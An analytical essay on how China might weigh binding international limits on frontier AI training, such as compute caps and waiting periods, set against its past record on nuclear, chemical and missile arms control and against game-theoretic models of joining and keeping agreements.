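# How China would weigh binding limits on frontier AI, compared with its past arms control commitments

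## What a limit on frontier AI would require, and what China has signed before

Since the early 1980s, the People's Republic of China has joined most of the major agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, after three decades outside nearly all of them. Scholars disagree about why. Some think Chinese officials gradually took on the norms of the institutions they had joined. Others think Beijing signed only agreements that demanded little of it or were useful. This disagreement used to matter mainly to specialists in nuclear diplomacy, but it matters more widely now because some researchers and heads of AI companies want limits on building the most capable AI systems, and a limit that left China out would probably not hold for long. To guess how Beijing would treat such a proposal, one has to know what a limit on AI would involve and what China has agreed to before.

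### What there is to limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Such a model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in the output and slightly adjusts the numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is, for example, a single multiplication of two numbers. Pre-training is the long first phase, on a very large body of data. Post-training then adapts the model or sharpens its skills. Inference is running the finished model for users, which uses the same hardware but doesn't change the numbers.

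Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel. The H100, made by the US company Nvidia, is the usual yardstick and performs about 10^15 operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates what a small cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do. If the chips use a coarser number format that doubles their speed, and are busy half the time, they perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in just under three hours.

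That gap is why people who want to limit AI keep proposing limits on compute. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and the hardware is expensive, specialized and made by very few firms. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

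### From a notice to a halt

A training limit is any rule that forbids, delays or conditions the training of some models. One kind is a compute cap, which is a ceiling on the computing power used to train a single model, or on the total that a developer or a country may use for training. A limit is binding if states are legally required to keep it and there is some way to check that they do. Joint declarations and dialogues are not binding in this sense.

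The mildest meaningful rule would require a government to notify the others before one of its developers trained a model above a certain size. Nobody would have to stop anything, but the notice would reveal something about who is building what.

A waiting period would require more. The current proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines frontier AI legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, but says it may lengthen this over time. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei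 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributed the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

The waiting period would slow AI progress only modestly, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). In the paper's forecasting model, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The result depends on the forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a government would give up fairly little by accepting the waiting period. So far, the rule is a proposal for American law. Amodei separately wants Washington to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and thinks that stopping or pausing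 development is neither feasible nor desirable.

The effect of a compute cap depends almost entirely on where it is set. A cap well above today's largest training runs would constrain developers only as their runs grew toward it, while a cap below them would effectively halt the development of general-purpose models, whatever the agreement was called. Some people want a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years and that the American lead over China is far too short to provide that time, which would make an agreement with Beijing close to a precondition of safety.

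### A strong limit, written out

The most detailed draft of a strong limit is by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group whose staff expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The draft would hold back its development, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI.

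The proposed agreement has three thresholds. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over the training code, open the data to supervised inspection, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely. The third threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is a ceiling on post-training, and it would cover any further training of models that predate the agreement. Anyone can already download many of those models from the internet, and a treaty can't undo that, but this rule would at least stop people from improving them by much.

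DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded the ceiling by then. They deliberately set it low to leave room for error, and they allow exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

A cap on training means little if nobody knows where the chips are, so much of the draft concerns hardware. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared facility, then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even within one country, would take two weeks' notice and an approval. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the governing council could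 limit how many the world makes in a year. (Whether inspectors could tell forbidden training from permitted use, once they had found the chips, is a harder problem and belongs with the question of dual use.)

The restrictions on research are the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues include them, with some reluctance, because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years under a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP, developers could do within the cap what would take 27 times as much compute today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind most current models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. The draft would therefore restrict research into better general training methods, training spread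 across many sites, and faster AI chips and better ways of making them. Drug discovery, climate modelling and other applied work could continue.

The plan depends on a coalition led by the United States and China. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council, every positive decision would need both of them to agree, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept the rules without being a party, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions, and if one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could act to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues assume that once Washington and Beijing agreed, they could bring in or hold back every other country.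 That seems plausible while so few firms make the chips, but less so the longer a deal takes.

No such agreement exists, and no governments are negotiating one. Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing. Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither arrangement restricts the training of any model. At the November summit, Trump also spoke against global rules that might constrain the technology,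 according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What China has signed

China came late to arms control. It refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, although the treaty would have recognized it as a nuclear power, and made its first disarmament speech at the United Nations only in 1971, the year it replaced Taiwan there. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, in 1984 and made most of its important commitments over the next sixteen years (Gallagher, 2019, *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*).

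| Commitment | Date | What China gave up | Who checks | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined 1984 | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectorate; members can complain to the UN Security Council | In force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined 1992 | Helping other states get nuclear weapons; China keeps its own | The IAEA, which in China sees only the civilian sites that Beijing offers | In force |
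| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | Making, holding or using chemical weapons | International inspectors, who also visit commercial chemical plants | In force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | A worldwide network of sensors; on-site inspections only after the treaty takes effect | China has not ratified; not in force |
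| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Accepted 1998 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Nobody | In force |
| Missile export pledges | 1994 and 2000 | Exporting ballistic missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction; helping others develop missiles covered by the main supplier regime | No agreed body; in practice, other governments' intelligence services | Political pledges, not treaties |
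| IAEA Additional Protocol | Signed 1998, in force 2002 | Some secrecy about nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons | The IAEA | In force, in a narrower form than the model text |

The entries vary widely in what they demand. The chemical weapons treaty is the only one that lets international inspectors into a large part of Chinese private industry, and China signed it the day it opened for signature. The laser protocol is much narrower, covering the use and transfer of one type of weapon but not research. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early, but concede that its wording would not stop anyone from building or testing such a laser. The missile pledges are looser still, and Gallagher notes that major questions remained about whether China was keeping them.

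China has also made promises about its conduct that involve no inspection. At its first nuclear test, in 1964, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In 1994 China and Russia made a similar promise to each other and agreed not to aim nuclear weapons at each other. China reached an understanding about targeting with the United States in 1998.

China has also turned down several arms control agreements. It has not joined the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the conventions against anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), or the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It resisted American pressure to join two US–Russian nuclear treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, and New START, which limited long-range weapons. In 1982, China offered that if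 the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop too and join talks on further cuts. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in November 2026, they produced general language about nuclear risks but no detailed arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

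A compute cap would differ from every commitment in the table, because none of them sets a numerical limit on something China continues to possess and use. China gave up some weapons entirely, promised not to transfer others, and has agreed to no limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. Scher and colleagues take their precedents for a numerical cap from agreements to which China was not a party: the 1922 Washington treaty on warship tonnage, the 1974 US–Soviet limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests, and the 1991 START treaty on warheads and launchers.

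## Two explanations of China's arms control record

None of China's major weapons treaties closely resembles a compute cap, so any guess about whether China would accept one has to rest on why it signed those treaties. If Chinese officials signed because they came to care about arms control, or about what other governments thought of them, years of talks on AI might change what China is willing to sign. If they signed because the terms suited them, the talks matter mostly as a chance to offer better terms.

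### Copying, shame and persuasion

According to the socialization reading, China came to keep its commitments partly because taking part in institutions changed what its officials valued, or how much they cared about standing. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston gives the fullest version in *Social States* (2007), which covers China's first two decades in international security institutions (1980–2000).

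Johnston chose China because it was a hard case for socialization. Its leaders had inherited from the Mao era a view of world politics as a struggle for power, it was new to these institutions, and it looked likely to become the main rival of the United States. Yet it took on commitments that, in Johnston's view, did not increase its relative power and sometimes limited what it could do. If socialization worked there, it could probably work in most places. Johnston interviewed more than 120 people for the project, both Chinese officials and practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore, according to a review of the book by the French political scientist Ambrosetti (2010).

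The book distinguishes three processes. In what Johnston calls mimicking, a newcomer that doesn't yet know a group's rules copies the other members out of caution. Social influence works through praise and shame. Officials still want what they wanted before, but they will give something up to win the group's approval. In persuasion, officials change their minds about how the world works or what is right.

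The evidence for mimicking comes from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for negotiating arms control treaties, which China joined in 1980. To keep up, the Foreign Ministry needed people who could draft working papers and argue about technical details instead of making speeches, so it copied the routines and offices of other members. As the negotiations became faster and more complicated, these specialists gained the expertise to coordinate policy across the government, in competition with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. By then many officials had a stake in China's continued participation, whether or not they believed in disarmament.

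Johnston's examples of social influence are two agreements from 1996, the nuclear test ban and a revised landmine protocol that set new manufacturing standards to make mines less dangerous to civilians. Both went against the army's interests, because it wanted to finish developing its warheads and made money selling mines. The diplomats looked for compromises to avoid blame and protect China's image as a responsible great power, especially after non-Western governments condemned the nuclear tests China held between 1993 and 1996.

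Johnston also discusses two cases in which shame failed. China refused to sign the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines, and it disregarded criticism of its human rights record. The landmine campaign had less influence on Beijing because it ran outside the usual negotiations between governments, with private organizations applying much of the public pressure. Shame seems to work much better when it comes from a group whose rules China already accepts than when it comes from outside campaigners, however strong their moral case.

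Persuasion has the weakest support. Johnston argues that it happened at the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue organized by Southeast Asian countries, where Chinese officials became convinced that states in the region could do better than each looking out for itself. Much of the evidence is official speeches and press coverage, and officials can change how they talk without changing what they think. Ambrosetti adds that Johnston has trouble ruling out a simpler explanation, that China wanted a counterweight to American pressure in those years.

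Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that the interviews were anonymous and took place between 1996 and 2001, so they can't show how Chinese thinking has changed since. Olson also notes that in some cases other governments offered China side payments, which Johnston treats as unimportant to socialization but a sceptic would want to examine more closely.

### American pressure

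The instrumental explanation is that China joins and keeps agreements when the material and diplomatic benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and otherwise stays out, evades or leaves. Evan Medeiros, an American specialist on China, developed a version in which many of those benefits and drawbacks came from the United States. In his thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which preceded his book *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), he asks why China cut back its nuclear and missile exports after the early 1980s. His answer draws on more than 40 interviews with Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 on the American side.

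The United States could offer China nuclear power technology, contracts to launch American satellites, high-level visits and the hope of better relations, including over Taiwan. It could also protest, suspend contacts or impose trade sanctions. By 2002 it had imposed sanctions six times over exports related to weapons of mass destruction.

Medeiros thinks China would probably not have made some of its promises without American pressure, including its missile pledges and its 1997 decision to rule out future nuclear cooperation with Iran, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty permitted such cooperation. In other cases the pressure sped up something already under way. During talks on nuclear trade in the early 1980s, for instance, Washington made clear that IAEA membership was a precondition, and China joined in 1984. But Medeiros finds no American influence on China's decisions to join the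 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These are large exceptions, and Medeiros doesn't claim that American pressure explains the whole record. The thesis explains the decision on the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the treaty's growing international support, global trends in arms control and China's own security interests.

American pressure also worked unevenly. Its success depended on whether Chinese officials accepted the norm in question, whether the government could control its own exporters, and what else Beijing wanted from its relations with the United States, Pakistan and Iran. Nuclear exports were easier to influence because support for the norm against spreading nuclear weapons was growing in China and the nuclear industry was small and centralized. Because Medeiros gives acceptance of the norm this role, his explanation includes a fair amount of Johnston's.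 The two even agree that China's community of arms control specialists came mainly from multilateral talks, though Medeiros gives American exchanges a supporting role.

The two explanations differ more over how durable the results are. Medeiros argues that because so many of China's promises came out of bargaining with Washington, Chinese officials came to see them as political concessions that depended on good relations. American plans for missile defense then led China to reverse some of its bilateral pledges and lose interest in new arms control treaties. Such reversals should be harder if officials have really made arms control a habit.

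Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a more plainly realist account, with less weight on American rewards. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) describes a Chinese tradition in which arms control is meant to protect military modernization, so China puts building weapons before reassuring rivals and stays highly secretive. China learned this partly from the early test bans. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to draw China into a treaty before it had tested a weapon. Wu explains in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that later proposals reinforced China's suspicion that the superpowers wrote restrictions for others once they had done enough testing themselves.

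### The nuclear test ban

Wu's account implies that China would stay out of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, or at least delay it. Johnston also expected a delay. According to Gallagher, his work based on evidence up to the autumn of 1995 predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not accept a complete ban in 1996 if this held back its nuclear forces. Within a year, China had dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, stopped trying to tie the treaty to a joint promise against first use, and signed. Johnston therefore gave the explanation in *Social States* after his more cynical forecast had failed.

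The argument that the treaty was a sacrifice for China starts with the number of tests. China had conducted about 45 by 1996, while the United States had conducted 1,030 by Gallagher's count and 1,050 by Wu's. A country with fewer test results for comparison can be less confident that a slightly altered warhead will work. Britain had conducted no more tests than China, but it also received American data. China also had less powerful computer simulations than the other nuclear powers and less money for checking old warheads.

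The ban also came at a bad time for China. It wanted to replace liquid-fuel missiles in fixed silos with solid-fuel missiles on mobile launchers, which are harder for an enemy to destroy. The new missiles needed smaller warheads with more explosive power for their weight. China was also considering missiles that carry several warheads each, a technology the other four recognized nuclear powers had already mastered. A ban would keep China behind them, and Wu thinks it did, and that it held China's program at a low technical level, particularly in reliability and new designs.

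The instrumental reply is that China finished its most important tests before signing the test ban. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban talks from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, records that China kept testing during the negotiations, including after the 1995 conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. But experts from China's own weapons laboratory and military have written that the ban cut the planned series short. Although they had some reason to emphasize the sacrifice, their claim fits what is known of the missile program. China most likely got some of the tests it wanted and gave up others.

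Beijing may also have expected to manage without nuclear tests. A column in The Japan Times, *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), suggested that China had signed the test ban because it saw a technical breakthrough coming. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, mentioned reports that Washington had offered to share some of its data and expertise with Britain and France, and potentially with Russia and China. If China signed partly for this help, it seems to have been disappointed. It wanted joint projects with the United States on maintaining warheads without explosions, but opposition in Congress ruled them out. China kept its testing moratorium anyway.

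The sacrifice may also have been smaller than the number of tests suggests. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy but noted that improving missiles had become more important than improving warheads. And China has never ratified the treaty. It has promised to do so as soon as the United States does, which lets it take credit for the promise while Washington's inaction keeps the full obligations away. (China's caution about on-site inspections in the negotiations is part of a longer story about access.)

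China's conduct after 1996 is harder to explain with the instrumental reading. India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998. The next year, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US Senate voted against ratifying the test ban. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defenses, which gave China more reason to want new warheads. Throughout, China kept its declared moratorium and helped build the monitoring network. A defender of the instrumental reading can answer that lost goodwill and American retaliation would still have outweighed the gains from testing. That may well be true, but it makes other countries' disapproval a large part of the reason not to test, which is close to Johnston's view.

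Gallagher offers a third explanation. In her view, Chinese officials thought the superpowers were finally accepting China's own idea of a small nuclear force kept only for retaliation. They decided that such a force could do without more tests, and they wanted to look responsible to developing countries that had long demanded a ban. They had not learned to value arms control as Americans did. This would explain why China signed the test ban in 1996 and has been so disappointed since. Later work on socialization leaves room for China to influence the superpowers in this way, and *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) cites research that treats socialization as a two-way process.

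### The alleged secret test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. Washington had voiced concerns about Chinese testing in 2019, but it had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

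A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the charge completely groundless and said that Washington wanted a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Hansler and Atwood reported for CNN, in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, that the accusation came a day after the last US–Russian nuclear treaty lapsed, while the administration was calling for a new agreement that would include China. So Washington had a motive for making the charge public then, but that doesn't show whether the charge was true.

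China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, then cited the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, in remarks published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, had first said that the network detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and Li took this as full proof that the charge was groundless. But in a fuller statement, the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had picked up two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

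By mid-February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site, but its pattern could come from either an explosion or an earthquake. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no sign of a test in satellite pictures, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

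DiNanno said that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the ground less. This works best in salt, where it has reduced an explosion's apparent size by as much as a factor of 70. In hard rock such as the granite at Lop Nur, a 2012 report by the US National Academies put the factor at 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons, well below what the network can reliably identify. According to the same report, tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve or check some warhead designs, while much smaller ones would mainly help with safety and simple weapons. A hidden test is therefore physically possible and could have been useful, but it would be technically risky because it is uncertain how well a cavity would muffle the explosion.

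On-site inspections might resolve the dispute, but they can't begin until nine more states, including China and the United States, ratify the treaty. By September 2026 Washington was holding quiet talks with China about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). At the end of that month, American scientists set off an underground chemical explosion to improve their ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

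Even a proven test would not clearly settle which of the two readings is right. It would easily fit the instrumental reading, since China would have gained something at little risk. But it would also fit social influence, because people who behave well to avoid shame have less reason to when no one is watching. It would be strong evidence only against persuasion, for which Johnston's evidence was already weak.

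### Missile exports and the nuclear buildup

Missile exports are the strongest evidence for the instrumental explanation. In the late 1980s, Chinese aerospace companies sold ballistic and cruise missiles, and sometimes the means of making them, to customers in the Middle East, South Asia and North Africa. The United States began to object in 1987. It wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export guidelines that a group of mostly Western suppliers had just agreed on. Over the next thirteen years, China made a series of promises and the United States imposed sanctions, which it waived or lifted in 1992, 1994 and 2000 as China gave or extended a commitment.

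Keeping these promises would have cost China money. Its large aerospace industry wanted the sales, although there seems to be no reliable total for the lost revenue. At least one deal, for M-9 missiles to Syria, fell through in the early 1990s, and Medeiros thinks Israeli diplomacy probably played a part. China also used missile exports to support Pakistan against India and to press Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. In return for keeping the promises, it could hope for access to American technology and business launching American satellites. It lost some of that reward when Congress tightened export controls at the end of the 1990s, which in effect ended the launches.

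China's conduct followed these incentives fairly closely. According to Medeiros, China read its pledges narrowly and reinterpreted them to justify further exports, while American officials overstated what it had promised. By the early 2000s the trade had shrunk to dual-use assistance for a few countries, but this still substantially helped missile programs in Pakistan and Iran. Medeiros credits Washington with the reduction because little else was pushing China to cut back.

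Johnston's theory would also predict weak restraint on missiles, however, so the case damages it less than it first appears. Chinese strategists did not regard missiles as weapons of mass destruction, and China's leaders saw the supplier guidelines as only a private arrangement among other countries. Chinese diplomats had no committee in which to spend a decade learning the routines, and China had no broad group of developing countries to disappoint. The missile record does show that how China treats promises made only to Washington, under pressure, is a poor guide to how it treats a widely supported treaty.

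Each side also has an explanation for China's more recent nuclear buildup. China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, by the estimates Wu uses, and China has been building 320 silos for long-range missiles. It has also rejected American calls for three-way talks with Russia. Under the instrumental reading, China is the weaker party and wants a force that could survive an American first strike, and a limit negotiated now would preserve its inferiority. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan also stress fear of changes in American nuclear strategy, an explanation that The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* disputes. The Chinese government says in a white paper of late 2025, carried by China Daily, that it keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level that national security requires. A defender of the socialization reading can reply that the norms China accepted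 covered nuclear testing, proliferation and first use, and that it has never promised to limit the size of its arsenal. The contacts that Johnston thought important have also declined, since the Pentagon stopped supporting one series of semi-official nuclear dialogues in 2019. Both explanations are possible, but the instrumental one needs fewer extra assumptions. The socialization reading is consistent with the buildup only if it is limited to the particular norms that China has accepted.

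### Why reputation settles so little

Chinese officials often talk about responsibility, but this is weak evidence for socialization. For example, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article published in China Daily in July 2026, presented thirty years without an announced nuclear test as proof of restraint and reliability. A government would publish such an article whether it valued a reputation for keeping agreements for its own sake or for what it can bring, such as votes at the United Nations, less nervous neighbors and foreign investment.

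The two motives are even harder to separate in China's case. Gallagher explains that Chinese strategists see national power as a mix of military, economic and political strength, and give political strength more weight than American realists usually do. If standing counts as a kind of power, then losing face is a material loss by China's own definition. Ambrosetti objects to Johnston's method on similar grounds, arguing that officials with a good reputation can obtain resources that others can't, and that powerful states help decide whom the world condemns. Medeiros lists the embarrassment of sanctions among Washington's tools, while Johnston would treat the same embarrassment as social influence.

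Promoting a norm can also serve a state's interests. China has long urged other nuclear states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in a University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2025), thinks Beijing wants the United States in particular to accept that each side is vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Chinese officials might also sincerely believe in the promise, but their speeches would sound much the same either way.

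Statements about responsibility are therefore weak evidence. Conduct tells more, in situations where a good reputation and a good bargain pull in different directions:

- The costs rise after China has joined. On the instrumental reading, China should reinterpret the agreement, evade it or leave soon after it stops paying. On the socialization reading, officials who have accepted the norm, or who dread the blame for breaking it, should hold on for a while at a loss.
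- Nobody is watching. The instrumental reading predicts cheating wherever it would pay and detection is unlikely. Officials who care only about shame might cheat too, but officials whom an institution has persuaded should comply even in secret.
- The United States breaks the agreement or walks away. On the instrumental reading, China should follow if its gains depended on American restraint or American rewards. The socialization reading leads one to expect that it will stay as long as most other members do, and take credit for the contrast. If Washington carries out its plan to resume nuclear tests, China's response will be unusually informative.
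- China's leaders change while the costs and benefits stay about the same. The instrumental reading predicts little change in policy. Socialization, by contrast, works on particular people and ministries, so compliance should weaken if those officials lose influence, unless their habits have become routine for the people who replace them.

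## When a state gains by joining a limit and by keeping it

To tell when a good reputation and a good bargain require different choices, one needs some idea of what the bargain is worth. A government has to judge this when it decides whether to join a limit and again each time it decides whether to keep it, and its answer can change after it joins.

### Joining

A state gains by joining a limit when

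*security from rivals' restraint + (weight × standing) + side payments > economic cost + military value forgone + cost of being inspected*

Each entry is a difference from what would happen if the state stayed out. The first entry counts only the restraint that rivals would give up if the state refused to join. The test ban can't take effect without China, and a cap agreed between Washington and Beijing would collapse without either, so in both cases much of the restraint depends on whether China joins. For AI, this entry includes the reduced chances that the United States gains a decisive lead and that an American system causes a catastrophe. It leaves out the danger from China's own systems, because China could reduce that without a treaty.

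Standing is the approval a state wins and the blame it avoids by joining. The weight is how much its officials care about standing. At a weight of 1, they value standing only for the practical benefits it brings. Side payments are rewards that other governments attach to the agreement, such as technology or an end to sanctions.

On the other side, the country gives up output and revenue, along with whatever the banned activity would have added to its forces. Inspections harm it mainly through the secrets that inspectors learn along the way. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that inspectors' salaries and travel usually cost very little compared with an arms race.

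Chinese officials in 1996 could know some of these entries fairly well. Nuclear tests earn no revenue, so the economic cost of the test ban was close to nothing. Weapons designers had to judge the military loss, but they could draw on about 45 tests. For a compute cap, a planner could estimate the cost of idle chips but little else. The economic cost depends on how much future models would have added to growth, and the military and security entries depend on what those models would be able to do. In both cases, one can only infer how much weight a government gives its standing from what it does.

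Attempts to score AI against older problems show how much judgement goes into such entries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) grades several problems on five dimensions, including the incentive to defect and the difficulty of enforcement, and gives AI governance an index of 3,981 and nuclear rivalry 1,000. The grades are the author's own, and each step up the scale multiplies a score by ten, so a difference of 0.6 in the average grade makes one index about four times the other. The ranking may well be right, but the size of the gap between the scores means very little.

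Vaynman (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement. According to Vaynman, rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring. Rivals that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

### Keeping

Once inside, a state gains by keeping the limit as long as

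*gain from cheating now < chance of detection × value of the agreement lost*

A state caught breaking the limit loses the net benefit it was still getting from the agreement and takes the blame for the breach. Its incentive to keep the limit therefore depends partly on how much it gained by joining. If it only just gained, it has little to lose by being caught, apart from its reputation.

Coe and Vaynman derive a more exact version from a model in which one state might secretly arm while another watches from outside. A deal without inspections can hold only if

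δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W is the cheater's expected payoff once armed, V is its payoff if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the surplus times the chance of losing it, either because the other side detects the effort or because the effort succeeds and everyone sees the result. The right side is the temptation to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

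The assumption that success becomes visible at once fits a warship better than an AI model, which a government could use secretly for months. If success can stay hidden, the first λ on the left shrinks or disappears, and compliance depends more on monitoring.

Detection doesn't have to be near certain, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative payoffs to analyze a mutual pause in AI development. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to find out in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and restarts. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no better than honest pausing. At that level, however, a government that misjudged its own interests and cheated anyway would still succeed about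 two times in three.

In Gan's example, pausing also saves money, which is doubtful for a country that expects large gains from AI. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, including 0.6 in saved development costs, and lost growth isn't counted separately. A further economic loss of more than 1.5 on the same scale would outweigh the entire gain from cooperating. The threat to restart development must also be believable. When Gan assumes an 80 percent risk of catastrophe from a race, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating during the first six months.

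How much a state gains by cheating depends on the head start it gets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) frames the choice as a trade-off between a higher chance of winning the race and a higher chance of catastrophe, so the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage. That advantage can grow while an agreement is in force. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work would catch the paused leader in 12 months at the start but in only 5.7 months after two years. Monitors would then have to work about twice as fast. They could still deter cheating, but paying for the monitoring would leave each country with 0.7, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would refuse to join a limit they would have kept.

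A state can just as rationally join and later cheat. A hidden program may become more tempting after the state signs, or the monitors may miss more than expected. The state may also have planned to cheat from the start, since a badly monitored agreement lets it gain its rivals' restraint while giving up less itself.

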